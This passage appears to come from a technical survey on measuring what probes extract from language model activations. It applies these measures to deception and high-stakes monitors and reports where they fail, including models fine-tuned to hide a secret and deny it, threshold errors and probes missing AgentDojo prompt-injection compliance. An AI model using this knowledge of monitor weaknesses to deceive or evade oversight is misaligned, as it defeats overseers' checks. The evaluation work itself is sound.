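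Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an estimate that fits and scores the predictors on the same $N$ examples. If the logarithm of every probability the family can output lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. It is large for a linear probe with more inputs than training examples, which is why such a probe could seem to find a full bit of information about coin tosses.

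The guarantee is loose in practice. With 10,000 examples, probabilities kept between 0.01 and 0.99, and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.36 bits, while a yes-or-no target has at most 1 bit. A held-out test set gives a much tighter estimate for a particular probe. The theorem is more useful for showing that restricting the family makes the error controllable, whereas Xu and colleagues describe the errors of recent mutual information estimators as poorly understood.

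### The same measure under another score

Nothing in the definition requires the logarithmic score. For any proper score $S$, the corresponding quantity is

$$R_{S,\mathcal{V}}(A \to X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[S(f_\varnothing, X)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[S(f_A, X)\right]$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the forecast that $f$ makes without the activations. The quantity can't be negative, because the reader can still ignore the activations. If the family contains every predictor, the best one announces the true posterior, and the formula gives the expected inaccuracy reduction $R_S(X;A)$. Xu and colleagues name DeGroot's work as the closest relative of theirs, since it attaches an uncertainty to every loss but doesn't limit the predictors. The formula above does both.

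In the example with two activations, a linear reader's Brier reduction is 0 before the rewrite and 0.25 after it. If a yes-or-no target is coded as 1 and 0, $R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(X)$ is the one-term Brier reduction for a reader whose forecasts are linear in the activations.

The family and the score are separate choices, and either can change which layer looks better. Suppose half of a model's answers are deceptive, and two layers provide the same evidence as Levinstein's two experiments. For every answer, the first layer gives a hint that is right 75% of the time. The second shows for certain whether an answer is deceptive, but only for one answer in five. If the family can express both, the first layer is better by Brier score and the second by log loss, as before. The first is also better by accuracy, at 75% against 60%.

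### Description length and the online code

Usable information is defined using the best predictor in the family, and it leaves out the effort of finding that predictor. Voita and Titov include this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has a model's activations and the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to send, but Bob needs the same probe to decode the message.

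The *online code* gets around this by letting Bob train the probe himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and random seed, and how to divide the $n$ labels into blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They get identical probes because they follow the same procedure.
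4. Alice uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the *codelength*:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(x_j \mid a_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In practice, nobody sends anything. The researcher trains probes on larger and larger parts of the data, scores each on the next block, and adds up the losses.

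In this made-up example, probes on two layers of a model predict a yes-or-no target with even odds. The table gives the probes' average loss on new cases, in bits per label, for each number of training labels.

| Training labels | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With 800 labels and blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 800, the codelengths are

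$$\text{early: } 100 + 100(0.60) + 200(0.55) + 400(0.52) = 478 \text{ bits}$$
$$\text{late: } 100 + 100(0.95) + 200(0.75) + 400(0.50) = 545 \text{ bits}$$

The early layer has the shorter code because a probe needs fewer labels to predict accurately from it, although a probe trained on all 800 labels does better on the late layer.

Researchers often report a *compression score*, the number of bits needed to send every label without a probe divided by the codelength. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare how well models of word formation encode the features of speech sounds in different languages, where the datasets differ in size. Here the scores are 800/478 = 1.67 and 800/545 = 1.47. The score can be misleading when the labels are unbalanced. If 95% of answers are honest, a probe that has learned only this base rate needs 0.286 bits per label and approaches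 a compression score of 3.5 without using the activations. Comparing the codelength with the entropy of the labels avoids this problem.

Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. She sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require, so a simple rule takes few bits to send. Training the probe to minimise the total code length also removes unneeded neurons. The online code is easier to implement because it works with an ordinary probe.

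### What final accuracy hides

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with parts of speech and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 also use the context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
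|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to transmit. The variational code used a larger probe for the random tags, keeping 214 and 137 units at the inputs to the second and third layers of weights, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags. In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

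In Voita and Titov's experiment, each word has a fixed random tag, so the tags are available at layer 0, and accuracy reflects this. Codelength measures how much a probe must learn before it can predict the tags. Their conclusion that only codelength is correct at layer 0 is therefore too strong.

Codelength can also distinguish layers on which probes are almost equally accurate. With one random seed, the probe was 97.48% accurate on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the ranking. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter code with all five seeds.

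A second experiment compared trained ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, a difference that could look unimportant. The online codelength was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 kilobits for the random one.

The two codes don't always agree, though Voita and Titov say that they do. For labelling named entities, layer 2 is slightly better by accuracy (95.3% against 95.0%) and by online code (26 kilobits against 27), but layer 1 is better by variational code (27 kilobits against 30). The same happens when classifying the relation between two nouns. These differences are small, but many of the differences between layers that researchers want to interpret are also small.

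### Information for a reader with limited data

Usable information is what a reader could extract after unlimited training. Pimentel and Cotterell, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, ask what a reader can extract after seeing a particular dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which has a prior over the possible settings of its predictors and updates it on the data. Let $p_\theta$ be the agent's resulting forecast. *Bayesian mutual information* is

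$$I_\theta(A \to X \mid d_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(X \mid d_N)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(X \mid A, d_N)\right]$$

The agent makes the forecasts, but the averages use the true frequencies. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, seeing the activations can make its forecasts worse, so the information can be negative.

The paper's example has a target and a signal that are independent and equally likely to take any of their values. The agent has seen no data and believes that the two tend to match. With two values, it gives a match a probability of 2/3. Without the signal, the agent forecasts ½ and has an expected loss of 1 bit. With the signal, its forecast gives the truth 2/3 half the time and 1/3 half the time, so its expected loss is

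$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 = 1.085 \text{ bits}$$

The mutual information is zero and the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, but based on its own beliefs, the agent expects the signal to reduce its uncertainty by 0.082 bits. An auditor with a mistaken theory of how hidden objectives show up would make the same error, and couldn't detect it by calculating from their own probabilities.

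Bayesian mutual information also violates the data-processing inequality, but for a different reason than usable information does. In the earlier example of subtracting an unknown average, the agent could do the subtraction but didn't know the average, which the processing supplied. Processing can increase usable information by doing a calculation that no predictor in the family can do, however much data the reader has seen.

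Under certain regularity conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches usable information as the amount of data grows. The usable information is measured for the family of models that the agent's prior gives some probability. If that family includes the true distribution, the limit is the mutual information.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted these curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes that ranged from a single example to each language's full collection. The probes predicted either a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to another word. On the relation task in English, the vectors from BERT and two similar models gave negative information when data were scarce, while fastText's fixed word vectors gave positive information. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, one of the BERT-type models, gave the most information. A full Bayesian agent would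 average over all plausible sets of weights, but these probes used only the single best-fitting set, which may account for part of the negative information.

### Which layer is easier to read?

The made-up learning curves show how the measures can disagree. The late layer has more usable information, at 0.70 bits against 0.50 for the early layer. If we treat the probe as the agent and assume it already knows the base rate, the Bayesian mutual information after 200 labels is 0.45 bits for the early layer and 0.25 for the late one. After 800 labels, it is 0.50 bits for the early layer and 0.60 for the late one. The early layer has the shorter codelength at 800 labels, but if we transmit another 800 with the probe trained on the first 800, the total codelength becomes 878 bits for the early layer and 865 for the late one.

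Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain such reversals with a curve of a probe's loss on new data against the number of training labels. The usual held-out loss is the curve's height at one point. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches as the number of labels goes to infinity, provided that the probe can represent the true probabilities. Codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two layers cross, the layers' ranking can change as the dataset grows.

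They found such a change in ELMo, again with parts of speech. Lower is better in both measures.

| Training labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Held-out loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Held-out loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 labels, layer 0 has the shortest codelength and layer 1 has the lowest held-out loss, though the 0.01 difference in loss is close to a tie. With the full dataset, layer 1 is best on both measures. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the two measures still disagreed when the probe had 31,936 labels. Raw pixels gave a lower loss than a learned compression of the images (0.10 against 0.13) but a longer code (5,002 against 4,898), because the probe learned more slowly from the pixels.

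Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss in advance and counting the labels a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, a probe on layer 1 of ELMo needs 237,967 labels, a probe on layer 2 needs the full 474,838, and a probe on layer 0 needs more than that. With only 461 labels, the measure returns "more than 461" for every layer, so the researcher knows it is too soon to rank them. The measure also works with scores other than the logarithmic score, as long as a probe's score keeps improving with more data.

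Comparing codelengths requires the same conditions as comparing held-out losses. A dataset's codelength grows without limit as labels are added, so two layers' codelengths are comparable only if they are computed on the same labels. Someone who has 800 labels and wants the best monitor should compare held-out losses after training on all 800. Codelength is more relevant to whether the activations represent a property simply. When the target is a property of a whole model, each labelled example is a model. Researchers rarely have more than a few dozen, so a measure that assumes unlimited training data has little bearing on what a probe can achieve.

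### Use on current models

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the accuracy of a light, typically linear classifier as the standard proxy for how accessible information is. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) instead measures gender information with the online code, because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on how the researcher sets them up.

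*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information about the correct answer to a question through the layers of Llama and other language models when the prompt supplies the relevant fact. It reads each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to intermediate activations. This reader is much narrower than a trained linear probe. A layer may contain the answer in a form that a linear probe could read but the output step can't, so a rise in the measure could mean only that the activations are getting closer to the format the model uses to produce words.

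Later layers aren't necessarily easier to read. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares layers in transformers and state-space models and finds that intermediate layers can give excellent representations for other tasks.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) adapts the online code to fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself, to find out whether fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. The measure is the codelength minus the bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. For the made-up layers at 800 labels, it gives 478 − 400 = 78 bits for the early layer and 545 − 320 = 225 bits for the late one, so a probe has to learn more from its training data to read the late layer. Random labels give a value near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps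 with new cases. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, and refers to a companion paper for experiments on real training runs. It doesn't apply the measure to probes of frozen activations.

A probe's score can also fall because the data have become less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects vary between studies. When the studies became noisier, the $R^2$ of probes for this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the highest $R^2$ any predictor could reach from the full input also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probes reached 84% of this limit before the change and 85% after it. Garg could calculate the limit exactly because the data were artificial. For text, researchers would have to estimate it with a strong predictor, and an estimate that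 is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

### What to report with the number

All these measures depend on choices that mutual information doesn't involve. For another researcher to check a result of "0.6 bits about deception", the report must include the probe and its training data, such as "a logistic regression trained on 800 labels, half of them deceptive". Reporting a codelength also requires the block sizes and the training procedure, because different procedures can give different codelengths for the same activations. For example, Voita and Titov train on all the earlier data at each step, while *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series forecasting model, keeps updating one probe and replays older examples to it. Reporting Bayesian mutual information also requires the agent's prior.

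The choice of family matters most when a researcher claims that information is absent. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of neural networks. On three datasets, networks in that family could extract little about the attribute, but networks in other families could still extract information about it. If the purpose is to keep a secret, the family should therefore include anything an attacker might use. For a monitor that has to run on every response, the right family is whatever fits the developer's compute budget.

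## From a probe's error rates to bits, Brier reduction and avoided cost

Few papers report a classifier's results in bits. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviews papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them and AUC at the third. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss. A reader can still calculate the other measures from a probe's error rates, but must first choose a base rate.

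### Two error rates and a base rate

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of cases that are positive (deceptive, say). The true positive rate $t$ is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of negatives that it flags. A flag then appears with probability $\varphi = \pi t + (1-\pi)f$. Write $h(x)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $x$. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can calculate it from the flag's side:

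$$I = h(\varphi) - \pi\,h(t) - (1-\pi)\,h(f)$$

The reduction in the one-term Brier score is

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = \frac{\big[\pi(1-\pi)(t-f)\big]^2}{\varphi(1-\varphi)}$$

Dividing this by the initial uncertainty, $\pi(1-\pi)$, gives the squared correlation between the flag and the target.

For avoided cost, suppose that a miss costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm and that correct verdicts cost nothing. Without the probe, the cheaper of the two blanket policies costs $\min(\pi c,\; 1-\pi)$ per case. With it, the observer picks the cheaper action separately for flagged and unflagged cases, at a total cost of

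$$\min\big(\pi t c,\; (1-\pi)f\big) + \min\big(\pi(1-t)c,\; (1-\pi)(1-f)\big)$$

Setting $c = 1$ gives the zero-one error.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones, and 1% of responses are deceptive. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged response is therefore deceptive with probability 95/194, or 49%, and an unflagged one with probability 5/9,806, or 0.05%. The table gives the uncertainty or cost per response before and after seeing the flag, first at this base rate and then when half of responses are deceptive. The cost of a miss is set at ten times that of a false alarm.

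| Measure | 1% deceptive: before → after | Removed | 50% deceptive: before → after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.0808 → 0.0256 | 68% | 1 → 0.185 | 82% |
| Brier (one-term) | 0.0099 → 0.0053 | 46% | 0.25 → 0.029 | 89% |
| Zero-one error | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0% | 0.50 → 0.03 | 94% |
| Expected cost | 0.10 → 0.0149 | 85% | 0.50 → 0.255 | 49% |

At the 1% base rate, the flag doesn't reduce guessing error, because a flagged response is still slightly more likely to be honest than deceptive, so "honest" remains the best guess for every response. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any response with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being deceptive, and a flagged response is far above that threshold.

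Changing the base rate to 50% reverses the order of the four measures. Without the probe, the lowest-cost policy is now to treat every response as deceptive, and its only errors are false alarms. Relying on the probe eliminates almost all of these false alarms but misses 5% of the deceptive responses, and each miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

If the observer would not otherwise act, a flag is worth acting on only when $t/f$ exceeds $(1-\pi)/(\pi c)$. At a 1% base rate, $t/f$ must exceed 99 to reduce zero-one error and 9.9 to reduce cost when $c = 10$. The probe's ratio is 95, so acting on its flags would reduce that cost but not zero-one error.

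These figures depend heavily on the false positive rate, which is hard to measure when it is small. If the probe actually flags 2% of honest responses instead of 1%, it removes 30% of the Brier uncertainty instead of 46%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formula for the number of independent negative cases needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is within a chosen limit. For a 5% limit, the minimum is 59 cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit.

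The error rates and the base rate also have to refer to the same unit. A monitor might check ten responses in a conversation, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the errors are independent, an entirely honest conversation sets off at least one alarm about 40% of the time, so you can't combine the 5% rate with a base rate for conversations.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Most probes output a score, and a researcher turns it into a flag by choosing a threshold. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the flag's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from (0, 0), where the probe flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUC is the area under this curve.

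AUC doesn't determine any of the four measures. It leaves out the base rate, because each axis is a rate within one class, and it merges all the thresholds into one number. A yes-or-no flag has a single point on its ROC curve, joined to the corners by straight lines, so its AUC is $(1+t-f)/2$. The three flags below all have an AUC of 0.97. The percentages are the shares removed at a 1% base rate, with misses again costing ten times as much as false alarms.

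| Positives caught | False positives | Entropy | Brier | Zero-one error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 95% | 1% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 85% |
| 99% | 5% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 50% |

A flag can improve even when the AUC falls. In one experiment, Gao trained a monitor to predict from activations whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, then retrained it with an objective that rewards good ranking only at false positive rates below 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives, the retrained monitor caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its false positive rate was 6.7% instead of 8.7%. A flag that is better on both rates is at least as good on all four measures, whatever the base rate. Gao treats this result as exploratory because he had already seen the test results, and a version designed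 for a 5% limit did worse than the original.

The whole ROC curve and the base rate $\pi$ are enough to calculate every measure, but the area under the curve can't replace the curve itself. Each segment of the curve covers a range of scores. If the true positive rate rises by $\Delta t$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta f$ over a segment, a case falls in that range with probability $w = \pi\Delta t + (1-\pi)\Delta f$, and a case in that range is positive with probability $\pi\Delta t / w$. These are the weights and posteriors used in the recipe for expected inaccuracy reduction.

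Gao reports two thresholds for an activation probe that detects high-stakes requests. The stricter one catches 50.0% of them with a 0.99% false positive rate, and the looser one catches 64.6% with a 1.99% rate. At a 1% base rate, the stricter flag alone removes 27% of the entropy about whether a request is high-stakes. Also knowing whether an unflagged request passed the looser threshold raises this to 33%. Papers that report a single threshold therefore understate the information in the probe's score. If two probes' ROC curves cross, which probe is better can depend on the measure.

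### Calibration and resolution

The calculations so far assume an observer who knows the correct probability of deception given each flag or score. A probe's own probabilities may be wrong even when it ranks cases well. Suppose a researcher trains the 95%/1% probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses. In that training set, 99.0% of flagged responses and 4.8% of unflagged ones are deceptive, so the probe learns to output those probabilities. If only 1% of responses are deceptive in use, the probe's expected log loss is 0.137 bits per response, compared with 0.081 bits for always predicting 1%. The probe's gain is therefore −0.056 bits, even though its AUC is still 0.97. Its Brier score is also worse, at 0.0124 compared with 0.0099 for the constant prediction.

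To find out what has gone wrong, we can split the expected score into three parts. Let $Q$ be the probe's forecast and $C$ the actual frequency of positives among the cases that receive that forecast. For any proper score,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(Q,X)] = \underbrace{H_S(\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{R_S(X;Q)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d_S(C,Q)]}_{\text{calibration loss}}$$

Here $H_S(\pi)$ is the expected inaccuracy of always announcing the base rate. *Resolution* is how much lower the expected inaccuracy is for an observer who knows the correct probability $C$ for each forecast $Q$. *Calibration loss* is the average penalty for announcing $Q$ instead of $C$. The penalty $d_S$ is the divergence associated with the score, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the logarithmic score. A probe's gain over the base rate is its resolution minus its calibration loss, which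 in the example is 0.0552 − 0.1116 = −0.0564 bits.

The names vary between authors. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), calibration was once called validity and later reliability. Many papers combine uncertainty and resolution into a "refinement" term, which is the loss that would remain after perfect calibration.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that the split into calibration and refinement is exact for any finite series of forecasts and any proper scoring rule, provided that the forecasts in each bin are identical. Probe scores rarely repeat, so most bins would contain a single case. With one case per bin, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and the split counts the entire loss as miscalibration. Researchers therefore have to group similar scores, which makes the split approximate.

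Good calibration isn't enough either, since a probe that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against forecasts, can't show the information lost when a classifier compresses its input into a score.

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to recalibrate on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. A strictly increasing conversion preserves the ranking, AUC and resolution and changes only the calibration loss. If only the base rate has changed, a simpler correction is to multiply the probe's odds by the new prior odds divided by the old. In the example, a flag's odds of 95 to 1 become 95 to 99, which gives the correct probability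 of 49%.

The held-out data have to resemble the cases the probe will be used on. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes' probabilities were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. But they had balanced their test sets so that half the requests were high-stakes. If such requests are rare in use, the same probabilities will probably be too high.

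The logarithmic score's sensitivity to confident errors remains a problem after recalibration. Over 1,000 responses at a 1% base rate, the calibrated flag reduces total log loss by about 55 bits. If it assigns one deceptive response a one-in-a-billion probability of deception instead of 0.05%, the loss on that response rises from 11 bits to 30, which cancels a third of the total reduction. Researchers who report bits should therefore set a floor and a ceiling for the probe's probabilities before testing it.

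### Published probes at a 1% base rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025, and Natarajan and colleagues built on its method. Its headline result was a true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all calibration responses. Setting the threshold from whole-response scores lowered the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

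Cooney and colleagues then retrained the probe for a range of newer models and tested it on two kinds of lies. In some tests, a prompt gave the model a reason to lie about trivia it could answer correctly. In others, fine-tuning had given the model a secret. For example, one model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and in its written reasoning it claimed to know her gender, but it denied this when asked. The probe's median AUC fell from 0.91 on the prompted lies to 0.75 on the trained lies, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

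Balanced accuracy is the average of $t$ and $1-f$, so these two figures imply that $t-f$ fell from 0.70 to 0.04. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flags 1% of honest answers in these tests, it catches about 71% of the prompted lies and 5% of the trained ones. These are rough estimates, because the published figures are medians over several models.

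The table converts these results and one from McKenzie and colleagues, whose best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% false positive rate. Every row assumes a 1% base rate, a 1% false positive rate and misses that are ten times as bad as false alarms.

| Test | Positives caught | Entropy removed | Brier removed | Cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play, as first reported | 96% | 70% | 47% | 86% |
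| The same, with the threshold corrected | 73.2% | 46% | 30% | 63% |
| Prompted lies about trivia | about 71% | 44% | 29% | 61% |
| Lies instilled by fine-tuning | about 5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| High-stakes requests | 43% | 22% | 12% | 33% |

None of these flags reduces zero-one error. The high-stakes probe looks much better by its mean AUC of about 0.92. On balanced data like McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, the same flag would save nothing at a cost ratio of ten to one, because more than a third of unflagged requests would be high-stakes and reviewing everything would have a lower expected cost. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a looser threshold that sends 20–40% of low-stakes requests on to a more expensive check.

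### Data unlike the training set

An AUC of 0.75 on trained lies means the probe's scores still contain some information about which answers are lies, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold. The rest seems to come from the kind of lie, because when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model conceal the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50 and its AUC 0.68. They also designed a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?". That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop to a median of 0.65 on trained lies is probably due to the fine-tuning.

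A probe can fail in this way even when the activations contain the information. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80% of each of their ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, far above the average for their probe trained on simple facts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports a similar recovery in Gemma 3 models. Probes trained on text in varied styles had a mean AUC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the earlier failures.

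But a new reason for lying is a bigger change than a new style. When Cooney and colleagues retrained their main probe on the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Examples from the setting where the probe will run help more reliably. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 of them, but nobody has such examples for hidden objectives in a new model.

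Probes trained on short prompts can also do poorly on long ones, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found with probes for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, so they designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or windows instead. They choose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false positives. With weights of $1-\pi$ for false positives and $\pi c$ for false negatives, this sum is the expected cost of acting on the flag.

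A threshold can become too strict or too lenient even when the probe still ranks cases well. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text an AI agent gets back from its tools. The probes had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. One had an AUC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried them out at least once. The threshold for Gao's main activation probe was too lenient. It was meant to allow false alarms on 10% of tasks but produced them on 18.7%. These rates can't be used in the formulas above, because each task has ten attempts and can count as both a false alarm and a detection.

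## Choosing the baseline a probe or explanation must beat

The bits, Brier reductions and avoided costs in the previous section measure what a probe adds to a base rate. A developer who monitors a model usually knows more than the base rate, because they can read the prompt and the response and may already run a cheaper monitor. A probe is useful to them only to the extent that it adds to this information, and even an accurate probe can add nothing.

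### Conditional information

Call whatever the observer already has the *baseline*, $B$. *Conditional mutual information* is the expected drop in the entropy of the target when an observer who has the baseline also sees the result:

$$I(X;Y\mid B) = H(X\mid B) - H(X\mid B,Y)$$

Any other score $S$ has a counterpart, with expected inaccuracy in place of entropy:

$$R_S(X;Y\mid B) = \sum_b P(b)\Big[H_S(P_b) - \sum_y P(y\mid b)\,H_S(P_{b,y})\Big]$$

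Here $P_b$ is the forecast of an observer who has only the baseline, and $P_{b,y}$ is the forecast of one who also has $y$. If the score is proper, this quantity can't be negative, but it can be larger or smaller than $R_S(X;Y)$.

In the table below, half of a model's answers are deceptive. Each cell gives the information a new signal provides alone, followed by the information it adds to the baseline.

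| Baseline | New signal | Bits | Brier (one-term) | Zero-one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text monitor's flag, right 80% of the time | A probe that always agrees with the monitor | 0.278 → 0 | 0.09 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 |
| The same monitor's flag | A probe that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 0.278 → 0.182 | 0.09 → 0.042 | 0.30 → 0 |
| Whether the model affirmed or denied a claim | Whether the model represents the claim as true | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.50 |

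In the last row, an answer is deceptive when the two facts conflict. If the facts are independent fair coin tosses, neither one alone gives any information about whether the answer is deceptive, but the two together determine it.

The result in the middle row depends on the score. The second flag never improves the observer's best guess, because it either agrees with the monitor or brings the odds back to even. But suppose a miss is again ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the observer should act on any answer with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being deceptive. Either flag alone is then worthless, because even an unflagged answer has a 20% chance of being deceptive. If neither flag appears, the chance falls to 6% and the observer can let the answer through. The second flag therefore reduces the average loss by the equivalent of 0.12 false alarms per answer, but only for an observer who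 already has the first.

Many papers score the signal and the baseline separately and subtract. For mutual information, the two approaches are related by

$$I(X;Y\mid B) = \big[I(X;Y) - I(X;B)\big] + I(X;B\mid Y)$$

The last term is the information that the baseline provides and the signal does not. Subtraction deducts this information from the signal's score, although the observer already has it from the baseline. In all three rows of the table, subtraction gives zero bits, while the signal adds 0, 0.182 and 1 bits.

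### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to usable information. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the words alone. Subtracting the word probe's score from the representation probe's score would then give a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly the part-of-speech information that the words lack.

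Their method trains two probes. One receives the baseline joined to the representation under study, and the other receives the baseline joined to a row of zeros. With log loss as the measure of performance, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to X \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid B, A)$$

They tested linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free layer 0 as the baseline. The table compares subtraction with conditional probing, in bits.

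| Target | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

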